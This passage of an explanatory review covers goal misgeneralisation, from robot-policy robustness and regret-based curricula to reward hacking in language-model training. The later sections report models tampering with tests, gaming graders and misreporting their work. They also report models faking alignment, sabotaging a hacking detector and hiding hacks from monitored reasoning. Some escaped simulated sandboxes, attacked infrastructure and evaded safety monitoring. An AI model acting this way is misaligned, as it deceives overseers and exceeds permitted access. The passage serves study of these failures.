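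Many recent robot policies start from large models pretrained on images and text, and then learn from many robot demonstrations. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six released policies on simulated tasks such as moving household objects. The policies succeeded in 96.5 to 98.1 per cent of attempts in familiar scenes. When the researchers altered the scenes without retraining the policies, average success fell to between about 71 and 85 per cent.

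Success rates depended heavily on what was changed. The four policies, out of six, that combine vision, language and action in the way just described all stayed above 90 per cent under new lighting or new backgrounds. Their success rates ranged from 40 to 71 per cent with a different camera position, and from 38 to 75 per cent with a different starting pose for the robot. According to *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which introduced these altered scenes, a moved camera causes policies to misjudge where the target object is, and a different starting pose disrupts the planned movement.

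Changes in colour and background cause many small game-playing agents to fail but have little effect on pretrained vision-language-action policies, and pretraining is a likely reason. Changes in geometry still cause these policies to fail frequently. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide to overall robustness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy with only 56 million parameters, trained from scratch, that succeeded in 69.7 per cent of attempts across all the altered scenes, including some with reworded instructions. When the camera was moved, it succeeded in 9.8 per cent of attempts, well below the rate for the pretrained policies.

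Camera position also affects real robots. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot had to place headphones on a stand with the camera in a new position. It succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, even though it had been trained on a mix of camera views. Training it to choose consistent actions across views raised successes to 14 of 30. On an easier task with a laptop lid, the same method succeeded every time.

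Robot policies of this kind usually learn by copying demonstrations, so their failures are evidence about large pretrained networks rather than reinforcement learning itself. *RobustVLA* (2025) notes that demonstrations seldom show how to recover from a mistake, so a single wrong movement can leave the policy in a situation it has never encountered. Reinforcement learning lets a policy learn from its own mistakes. *π_RL* (2025) found that this training made pretrained robot policies more robust to changes in appearance and in the effects of movements, but the gains did not carry over well to new task objectives.

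Improvements on real robots are encouraging but small. *VLaRL* (2026) left a pretrained policy unchanged and used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a second network that corrects its actions. With unfamiliar objects, successful block pushes rose from 16 to 23 out of 40 attempts and successful cup stacks rose from 22 to 25 out of 40, though either improvement could be due to chance.

Leaving the pretrained policy unchanged also preserves its existing abilities. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning a vision-language model on robot actions can weaken its general reasoning. The resulting robot policy may therefore handle unfamiliar instructions less well than the original model.

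## Widening the training distribution and searching it for failures

Many of the failures described so far involve something that never varied in training, such as the coin's position in CoinRun or the starting position in Amidar. Designers can respond by varying more features of the training levels, or by searching for levels where the current policy does badly and training on those.

### Random variation

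Domain randomisation is used because a simulator's settings, such as a mass or a friction coefficient, are only estimates. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes the usual procedure of drawing each setting at random during training from values near the best estimate. A policy that works only at one exact value then earns less on average than one that copes with the whole range. The paper applies this to a cart that must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it, and transfers the controller from simulation to a real cart without further training.

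Procedural generation extends the idea to layouts by using a program to build each level from a random number. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how many training levels an agent needs to generalize. They trained agents on different numbers of levels, for the same number of steps, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. They did the same with randomly generated mazes.

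| Training levels | CoinRun: training levels solved | CoinRun: new levels solved | Mazes: training levels solved | Mazes: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | not tested | not tested |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 92% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% | 93% | 78% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 87% |
| Unlimited | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

An agent's score on its training levels barely predicts how well it does on new ones. The number of training levels it needs to generalize depends on the game. CoinRun agents closed most of the gap between their scores on training and new levels with 4,000 training levels, while maze agents still had a clear gap at 16,000.

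Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on the 16 Procgen games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where completing one level leads to the next. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the levels showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

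### When every layout shares the proxy

CoinRun's standard test levels also have the coin at the far right, so solving 98 per cent of them does not show whether an agent is heading for the coin or just going right.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated Langosco and colleagues' test of a trained *CoinRun* agent on levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels. A simple script that kept moving right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, which would mean it mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its way.

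The share of levels that distinguish the goal from a proxy does not depend on the number of levels. If the coin is always on the right, that share is zero whether there are 100 levels or a million. If the coin is elsewhere in one level in 1,000, a set of 16,000 levels contains about 16 distinguishing levels, but they contribute only 0.1 per cent of the average return. Adding levels makes it harder to succeed by memorising them, but it does not penalise a proxy that works in nearly all of them. To penalise such a proxy, the designer has to vary how it relates to the goal.

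### From simulation to robots

The clearest practical evidence for randomisation comes from robotics. According to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a vision system trained in 2017 only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions could locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. OpenAI later trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube by widening the random ranges as the policy improved. But randomising the dynamics was not enough for four-legged robots, and engineers first had to model the motors more accurately, then randomise only what remained uncertain.

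The choice of which features to vary in training can matter more than how many are varied. *VLK* (2026) tested a walking humanoid in simulation under changing lighting and camera conditions. The robot succeeded in 41 per cent of attempts when its training images had no such variation, 48 per cent when only the cameras varied, 87 per cent when only the lighting varied and 90 per cent when both did.

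*AffordSim* (2026) tested simulation-trained policies on a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. The best policy succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts, but in only 10 per cent if the object's position had not varied in training. Its success rate was 30 per cent with a 10-centimetre range of training positions, 50 per cent with 20 centimetres and 40 per cent with 30 centimetres. Each figure comes from ten attempts, and the wider ranges came with more demonstrations, so this is only weak evidence about the best range.

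Variation in simulation can also make up for a lack of real data. *Zero-HLM* (2026) compared a humanoid policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations per task with one trained on 100 real ones. When the researchers changed the positions of the robot, table and objects, the policy trained in simulation succeeded in 69 per cent of real-world attempts, compared with 23 per cent for the policy trained on real data. The simulated set was eight times as large, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

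Small physical differences can still make a policy trained this way fail. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a robot trained with domain randomisation lifted an object in only 36.7 per cent of attempts after the table was raised by 6 millimetres. Fitting a flexible gripper, without retraining the policy, increased this to 63.3 per cent, so it is sometimes easier to make the hardware more tolerant than to train for every error.

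### Minimax regret

Random variation rarely produces a rare level, and average return gives that level little weight. Regret-based training instead looks for the distribution of levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. Let $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average regret of policy $\pi$ over levels drawn from distribution $\Lambda$. The minimax expected regret objective is

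$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\Lambda}\, G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

An adversary chooses the distribution that maximizes a policy's regret, and the goal of training is to find the policy whose maximum regret is smallest.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if a policy's maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They assume that the policy can observe the whole level. A single policy could then act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero and the trained policy's maximum regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret there is also at most $\varepsilon$.

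Training on average return gives a weaker guarantee than minimax regret. By Theorem 1, it can accept a mouse that always goes to the corner if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough. Minimax regret rules this mouse out however rare those mazes were in the original distribution. The adversary can choose those mazes every time, so the mouse's maximum regret is close to 1. If an imperfect adversary finds a distribution within $\delta$ of the worst one, the bound on the loss becomes $\varepsilon + \delta$.

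The guarantee is also weaker when the policy cannot observe everything. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse can open only one. Even the best policy has an expected regret of 0.5 if the adversary chooses these levels. A policy with a regret of 0.5 in ordinary mazes still satisfies the objective, because improving in those mazes would not lower its maximum regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refinement that continues to reduce regret in the other levels.

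Training on the levels with the lowest return fails when some levels are impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner maze. For most training mixes, the cheese was unreachable in about 80 per cent of the levels that the search collected, and the policies did badly even in ordinary mazes. Impossible levels have zero regret, because even the best policy earns nothing in them.

### The search loop

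Practical methods approximate the adversary with a stored collection of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them, prioritised level replay (PLR) and ACCEL, which also edits levels. The loop has five steps:

1. Sample a batch of new levels from the original training distribution.
2. Run the current policy in them and estimate its regret, without training on the results.
3. Keep the levels with the highest estimated regret, up to 4,096 in these experiments.
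4. Choose levels from the collection, favouring high regret, train the policy on them and update their regret estimates.
5. In ACCEL, make 12 small random edits to each level just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keep the new version if its regret is high enough.

The loop repeats these steps throughout training, choosing at random whether to sample new levels or train on stored ones. A level drops out of the collection once the policy has mastered it and other levels have higher regret.

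The policy's weaknesses now influence what it trains on next. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the learning problem therefore changes during training. The result is also harder to predict, because the original distribution no longer determines how often the policy trains on each level.

### What the search achieved

Every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested succeeded in the corner maze when 1 per cent of training levels were distinguishing levels, while plain domain randomisation needed about 10 per cent.

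They also gave the search exact regret values, which a program calculated by solving each level. With these, ACCEL remained robust in all three of their games at every positive share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. Their settings imply that a run in the corner maze samples roughly 1.5 million new levels, so only about 15 would be distinguishing at that share. Plain randomisation would train on each of those once, whereas ACCEL can store one, train on it repeatedly and make many variants with the cheese in the same place.

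The search took about twice as long per run, but training longer with plain randomisation would not have closed the gap. In the dish game, with very few distinguishing levels, plain randomisation did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Maps of success in one maze showed that some regret-based policies still failed at isolated cheese positions.

In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL did worse than plain randomisation when its regret estimates were poor. Without a program that solves the level, the researchers estimated regret as the highest return any attempt had earned on that level, minus the current policy's average return. When chests are scarce, a policy is unlikely to open them quickly by chance, so the highest return so far can be well below what is possible. If a mouse always makes the same detour for useless keys, its highest and average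 returns are nearly equal, so the level appears to have almost no regret and the search passes over it when it should have kept it.

### Estimating regret without knowing the best policy

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best policy for each level, which is usually unavailable. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue that common estimates miss the hardest levels because they score a level highly only when some attempts at it go well. Their example is a maze with a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can walk round the door, but it most needs to practise the few where it has to find a key first.

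Their alternative uses the critic's estimates of future reward. If $V(s_t)$ is the current policy's true expected return from the state at step $t$, and nothing in the environment is random, then

$$\text{regret} \ge \max_t\left[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\right] - V(s_0).$$

Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.2 at the start and reaches a state where the bracketed sum is 0.9, but then takes a wrong turn and earns nothing. The best policy could still earn at least 0.9, so regret is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Mead and colleagues found that an estimate based on this idea worked better than existing ones.

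In practice, the critic may overestimate the value of impossible levels. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. This could also exclude levels where a policy pursuing a proxy has never reached the intended goal. They did not test the method for goal misgeneralisation.

Another approach scores levels by learnability instead of estimated regret. If the policy solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p = 0.5$. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score to choose levels that the agent solves only some of the time. The score suits teaching skills, but a mouse that ignores cheese outside the corner may solve levels with cheese elsewhere so rarely that they score close to zero.

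Searching is harder in larger environments because random sampling seldom produces the important levels. Mead and colleagues found that replay methods failed in these environments. They instead trained a generator that builds each level while the agent explores it, so the generator gets feedback on each part. This worked much better in large mazes.

### The levels must be reachable and the reward correct

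The search works without advance knowledge of the proxy goal, but it needs some way to produce levels where the proxy fails. In the main experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, edits never moved the cheese out of the corner, so if the original distribution had no levels with the cheese elsewhere, the search could not create any. When they allowed edits to move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even without such levels in the original distribution. The designer therefore has to realise that the cheese might move, but not that the mouse might learn to prefer the corner.

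A search over a robot simulator's settings can find only failures that the simulator can represent. If the simulator cannot represent a wet floor, the search will not find failures on wet floors, and Theorem 2 does not cover them.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the levels the search finds, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in unusual cases. If a designer applied the method to the boat race described earlier, with the game's points as the reward, a course with a high-scoring loop that the boat had not yet discovered would have high regret. The search would select that course and help the boat learn to circle. Regret-based training makes a policy pursue the stated reward more reliably, so it can make a mistaken reward more harmful.

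### Robust and adaptive policies

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared two older ways of preparing policies for varied physics. Robust training looks for one policy that works even in bad conditions. Their example, EPOpt, eventually trains only on the 10% of episodes with the lowest reward. Adaptive training gives the policy a memory of its recent actions and rewards so it can infer which environment it is in. Their example, RL², keeps this memory across several episodes in the same environment.

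Packer and colleagues tested the robust and adaptive methods on six simulated control tasks with varying masses, lengths, forces or friction. An ordinary algorithm, A2C, trained on the varied tasks, succeeded 77 per cent of the time under similar variation. Robust training raised the success rate of another algorithm, PPO, from 71 to 85 per cent, but it almost always failed when combined with A2C. The adaptive versions succeeded 46 per cent of the time with A2C and 30 per cent with PPO. They concluded that ordinary training on varied environments generally worked better than the specialised methods.

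This is weak evidence against adaptation itself. PPO with a similar memory network did poorly even when the physics never changed, so the network may have been hard to train within the 15,000 episodes allowed. On the one task where adaptive A2C worked well, balancing a pendulum, it succeeded almost every time under familiar variation and 82 per cent of the time in the harder tests. EPOpt selects episodes by low reward instead of regret, so it may focus its training on environments where no policy could do well. All these tests changed the physics but not the goal, so they do not show whether either method prevents goal misgeneralisation.

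### Learning several candidate goals

If the training levels fit more than one goal, a system could learn several candidates and choose between them later. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. The agent trained with the coin always on the right, then explored 50 unrewarded levels with the coin in random places. ACE used the differences between the two sets of images to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

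A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and choose the right reward. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of new levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for the standard agent. Another version, which maximised the average of the two rewards and needed no human choice, got the coin in 65.4 per cent.

Each figure comes from 50,000 test levels, so chance in testing cannot explain the differences, but Armstrong and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The method doesn't need rewards from the new levels, but it does need images from levels where the two goals call for different behavior. It also works only if the intended goal is among the candidates. A person can easily choose between a coin and a wall, but two candidate goals for a complex task might differ in ways that a few images would not show.

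## Flawed tasks and graders in language-model training

Adding levels that separate two goals helps only if those levels reward the intended goal, and a flawed grader can reward the other one. Suppose a designer wants working code and grades it by running a set of tests. Writing working code and making the tests pass earn the same reward wherever the tests are sound. The rewards differ only in tasks where the tests are wrong or the model can interfere with them, and in those tasks making the tests pass earns more. Adding more of these tasks would therefore strengthen the proxy goal of making the tests pass.

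### From one exploit to a habit

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task. One attempt tampers with the tests and passes. The other seven are honest, and three of them pass. If the algorithm subtracts the average of the other seven scores from each attempt's score, every pass gets an advantage of 0.57 and every failure gets −0.57. The advantages of the seven honest attempts therefore add up to −0.57. The update strengthens the three honest solutions that worked, but it makes tampering more common and honest work as a whole less common.

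The effect is stronger if the task has no honest solution, perhaps because a test contains an error. The tampering attempt then gets an advantage of 1, and each of the seven honest attempts gets −1/7. If the model had not found the exploit, all eight attempts would have failed, and the task would have wasted computing time without affecting training. Once the model learns to use the exploit, the task rewards only cheating.

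The same reasoning applies to any trait that some attempts have and others lack. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with the trait, and suppose a small update of size $\eta$ raises the probability of each attempt in proportion to its advantage. The share then changes by

$$\Delta p \approx \eta\, p(1-p)\left(\bar{A}_{\text{with}} - \bar{A}_{\text{without}}\right),$$

where the bars denote average advantages. The trait need not have caused the higher scores. If attempts that tamper with tests also tend to contain reassuring comments, the comments become more common too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures.

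This formula covers only the task being trained on. A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update can also change its behaviour on other tasks. Tampering might become more likely because the model has learned a trick for one kind of test file, learned to look for whatever the grader checks, or become less inclined to do what its users want. Each of these lets the model pass the flawed task, so the reward does not determine which one it learns.

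### How far hacking spread in an experiment

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how far reward hacking can spread. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to fool coding tests, either by training it on synthetic documents describing the exploits or by putting hints in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, which they had selected because the exploits worked there.

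The information mattered because a strategy that the model rarely tries spreads very slowly, as the two-strategy calculation showed. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that even documents that discussed hacking by Claude without demonstrating it could raise or lower how often a model hacked.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' model learned to reward-hack, as they expected. Around the same point in training, it also began to misbehave on tests unrelated to the coding tasks, although training had not directly rewarded this misbehavior. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. It also cooperated with fictional malicious actors. In one test, when it worked as a coding agent on the project's own code, which included tools for detecting reward hacking,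 it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

The researchers then applied standard safety training, which rewards responses that people prefer, using ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, which required it to use tools over several steps. This failure resembles that of the mouse that learned to go to the corner. If all the safety prompts are conversations, a policy that behaves well only in conversations gets as much reward as one that behaves well everywhere. A developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

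Three remedies were effective:

- **Preventing the hacking.** If the model never learned to exploit the environments, the wider misbehaviour did not appear.
- **More varied safety training.** Adding agentic situations to the chat prompts extended the good behaviour to agentic tests.
- **Changing the training instructions.** Telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to hack.

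The experiment shows what heavy reward hacking can do to a model. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers supplied the exploits and chose environments where those exploits worked.

### One line in the training prompt

The last remedy, known as inoculation prompting, changed a single line of the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each task. One version asked the model to hack whenever it could, because this would help the developers understand their environments. With this line, the model hacked in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but its misbehaviour on the other tests was 75 to 90 per cent lower than without it.

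Both conditions used the same coding tasks, tests and reward for passing the tests. Only the instruction differed, and the model could earn full reward for hacking with or without it. Because the prompt is part of a language model's environment, changing the instruction changed the environment before training. The two resulting policies behaved nearly the same on the training tasks but very differently elsewhere.

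MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that a pretrained model associates cheating with other bad behaviour because the two go together in the text it learned from. Training it to cheat against its developers' wishes therefore strengthens the other bad behaviour too. If the developers have asked for the exploit, the model can use it and still be helpful.

A simplified calculation shows how much one line of a prompt could matter. Suppose a model starts out 99 per cent likely to act as a cooperative assistant and 1 per cent likely to act as one that disregards its developers. The uncooperative assistant uses an available exploit 90 per cent of the time regardless of the prompt, while the cooperative assistant's rate depends on the prompt. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an attempt containing the exploit came from the uncooperative assistant.

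| Training instruction | Cooperative assistant uses the exploit | Probability that an exploit came from the uncooperative assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits are forbidden | 0.1% | 90% |
| No mention of exploits | 1% | 48% |
| Exploits are welcome | 80% | 1% |

Reinforcing the exploit strengthens whatever produced it, which in the bottom row is nearly always the cooperative assistant. The percentages are invented, and a network does not contain two separate assistants, so the table illustrates the explanation but does not test it. It suggests that forbidding an exploit could backfire if the grader still rewards it, because training then rewards disobedience as well. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a research institute concerned with AI risk, reports that in practice agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while referring to those instructions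 in their reasoning.

A related experiment, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, used supervised training on demonstrations of test hacking. The training prompts asked for the hacks, and the model did not pick up hacking as a habit.

Inoculation limits the damage from a flawed environment but does not make the environment useful, because a model that passes almost every coding task by cheating learns little about coding from those tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe inoculation as a partial remedy and cite later work in which inoculated models still generalised in undesirable ways.

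### Flaws in production training

On 31 August 2026, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic described how flawed tasks and graders had affected its training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

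In February 2026, some prompts used in reinforcement learning for a model called Mythos Preview mentioned a reviewer. The model started leaving notes for this reviewer in its code and answers, even when the prompt did not mention one. It also piled up disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing.

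Both steps were probably necessary. If the developers had only fixed the environments, the notes to the reviewer might have persisted wherever they did not reduce the reward. The same pressures would probably have produced the same habits again if the developers had gone back without fixing the environments.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and flaws accumulated faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software and the review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing them.

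That figure includes broken tasks and configuration errors as well as reward hacking, so the share of environments that rewarded cheating was smaller by an unknown amount. It also counts every environment equally, though some may supply far more training attempts than others. The effect on the model depends on how often it trains on each flawed environment, how often it finds the exploit there and how much reward the exploit earns. A small share may still be harmful. If the model cheats successfully in half of its attempts at 2 per cent of environments, and each environment supplies the same number of attempts, a run of a million attempts contains 10,000 rewarded examples of cheating.

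Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also cited its reinforcement-learning environments as a source of similar problems.

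To see what these flaws could do on their own, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on the recent incidents, with another language model simulating the results of each action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated infrastructure belonging to Anthropic and other companies. It also tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several publicly available Claude models all misbehaved less.

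The comparison with the earlier version is strong evidence that training on these environments caused the change. It is less certain that milder flaws caused the real incidents. Every environment in the experiment was hackable, whereas only a minority are flawed in production training. Anthropic suspects that imperfect filtering contributed to the incidents but does not regard it as the only cause. It also found that training environments designed to encourage aligned behaviour could substantially reduce hacking, so the effect of a flawed environment depends partly on the other environments used in training.

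### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. Most developers avoid rewarding or penalising this text, because a penalty might teach the model to conceal its reasoning. Anthropic nevertheless found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its runs, and traced this to several configuration errors.

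*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), gives the details, which *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. The run was small and was not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

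Over the same period, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. If those signs track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model discussed cheating would have seen a large improvement, even though cheating increased.

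The penalty produced this result because it applied to what the grader could see. An attempt that used a shortcut lost reward only if it discussed the shortcut. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. Xu's example of a model that learned to cheat without revealing it involved a deliberate penalty, but in Google's case a setting that controlled which text the grader received was enough to have this effect.

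Models are still fairly open about most reward hacking. MIRI cites a benchmark study by Thaman in which 72 per cent of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. This openness is useful to developers, and a mistake of this kind can reduce it without anyone noticing.

### Learning to follow the grader

A model trained on many graded tasks could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than any single exploit. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

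Earlier work found several frontier models reasoning about graders without any prompting. Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect this, however, because the model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. Stating a grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's preferred style.

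Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy does what the grader prefers in its documents, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy does that same thing although its grader prefers the opposite, the measure of reward-seeking is

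$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

The second authority is necessary because a model that learned only what the grader wanted might assume that users wanted the same thing. In early experiments without a second authority, the method could not determine which authority a model had been trained to please. When both were included, it identified the correct authority in three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

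They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and breaking the promise allowed it to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
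|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a test with a grader known to reward honesty would have made the additional training look beneficial.

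Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preferences also tended to influence coding style more as training continued, though the strength of the trend varied. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, which makes it unlikely that the late version had only become better at learning from documents.

The two versions differed less in how often they reasoned explicitly about the grader. On a separate set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, both discussed it in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model's unwritten reasoning about graders, detected in its internal activity, increased during training.

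The o3 results come from one training run, so they cannot show how much the trend would vary with the random seed or the choice of tasks. Both sets of synthetic documents also had the side effect of making broken promises much less common in the early version, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. But a second experiment supports a link with reward hacking. Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

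A tendency to seek reward would be difficult to train away. Moving the coin in CoinRun penalised a policy that always went right, because the reward was still correct in the new levels. But a model that seeks reward works out what the grader rewards in each new task, so it can earn full reward in all of them. It behaves differently from a model that follows the developer's intentions only when the grader is wrong, and in those tasks it earns more reward.

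### Does the behaviour stay in test-like settings?

One objection to treating these results as alarming is that the models optimize only for their score on the current task. If so, they should behave well when there is no grader, and most conversations with users would be unaffected.

The best evidence for this view comes from a model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments. It appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a harmful action that would earn a high score. The researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as context-specific, since a model might think about graders when writing code but not in ordinary chat.

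MacDiarmid and colleagues' model reasoned about hidden aims when asked a simple question about its goals, and it sabotaged a detector even though doing so earned it no reward. The later model's misbehaviour was narrower, but the two experiments used different models and environments, so their results do not show which difference was responsible.

It is also unclear what counts as a "test-like setting". Mythos Preview wrote to a reviewer on tasks that had no reviewer, so a model can act as though someone is grading it when nobody is. In one simulation, the model trained on 80 hackable environments attacked another company's systems even after describing them as real. Much of the work that companies give to AI agents also resembles training, with automated tests to pass, a reviewer to satisfy and a monitor checking for forbidden actions. A habit that appears only under those conditions could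 still affect a large share of real use.

A model's good behaviour without a grader does not establish what it has learned. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* discusses the common reaction that o3, at the end of its capabilities training, was merely seeking reward within each episode, and responds that "we can't tell what it is". While graders were present, a model that wanted high scores for their own sake would behave the same as one that used high scores to protect some longer-term aim.

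A model can undergo heavy reinforcement learning without ending up cheating often. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the testing organisation METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. By December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) had reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better training environments could explain that improvement, but so could models learning to predict more accurately which behaviour evaluators penalise.

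## The starting model and the mix of training tasks

Reinforcement learning of a language model starts from a network already trained on a large amount of text, and usually on example conversations too. Two developers who use the same tasks and grader can end up with different policies if they start from different models.

The penalty for departing from the starting model, mentioned earlier, shows how this works. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. For any two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the best policy $\pi$ satisfies

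$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}.$$

Suppose a coding task has a readable solution and an obscure one, and both pass the tests. Their rewards are equal, so the exponential is 1, and the trained model keeps the starting model's ratio of readable to obscure solutions, whether that is 9:1 or 1:9. A bonus of $2.2\beta$ for readable code would only bring a model that starts at 1:9 to an even split. The starting model still matters without the penalty, because strategies it rarely tries are slow to become more common.

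### Rewards that carry no information

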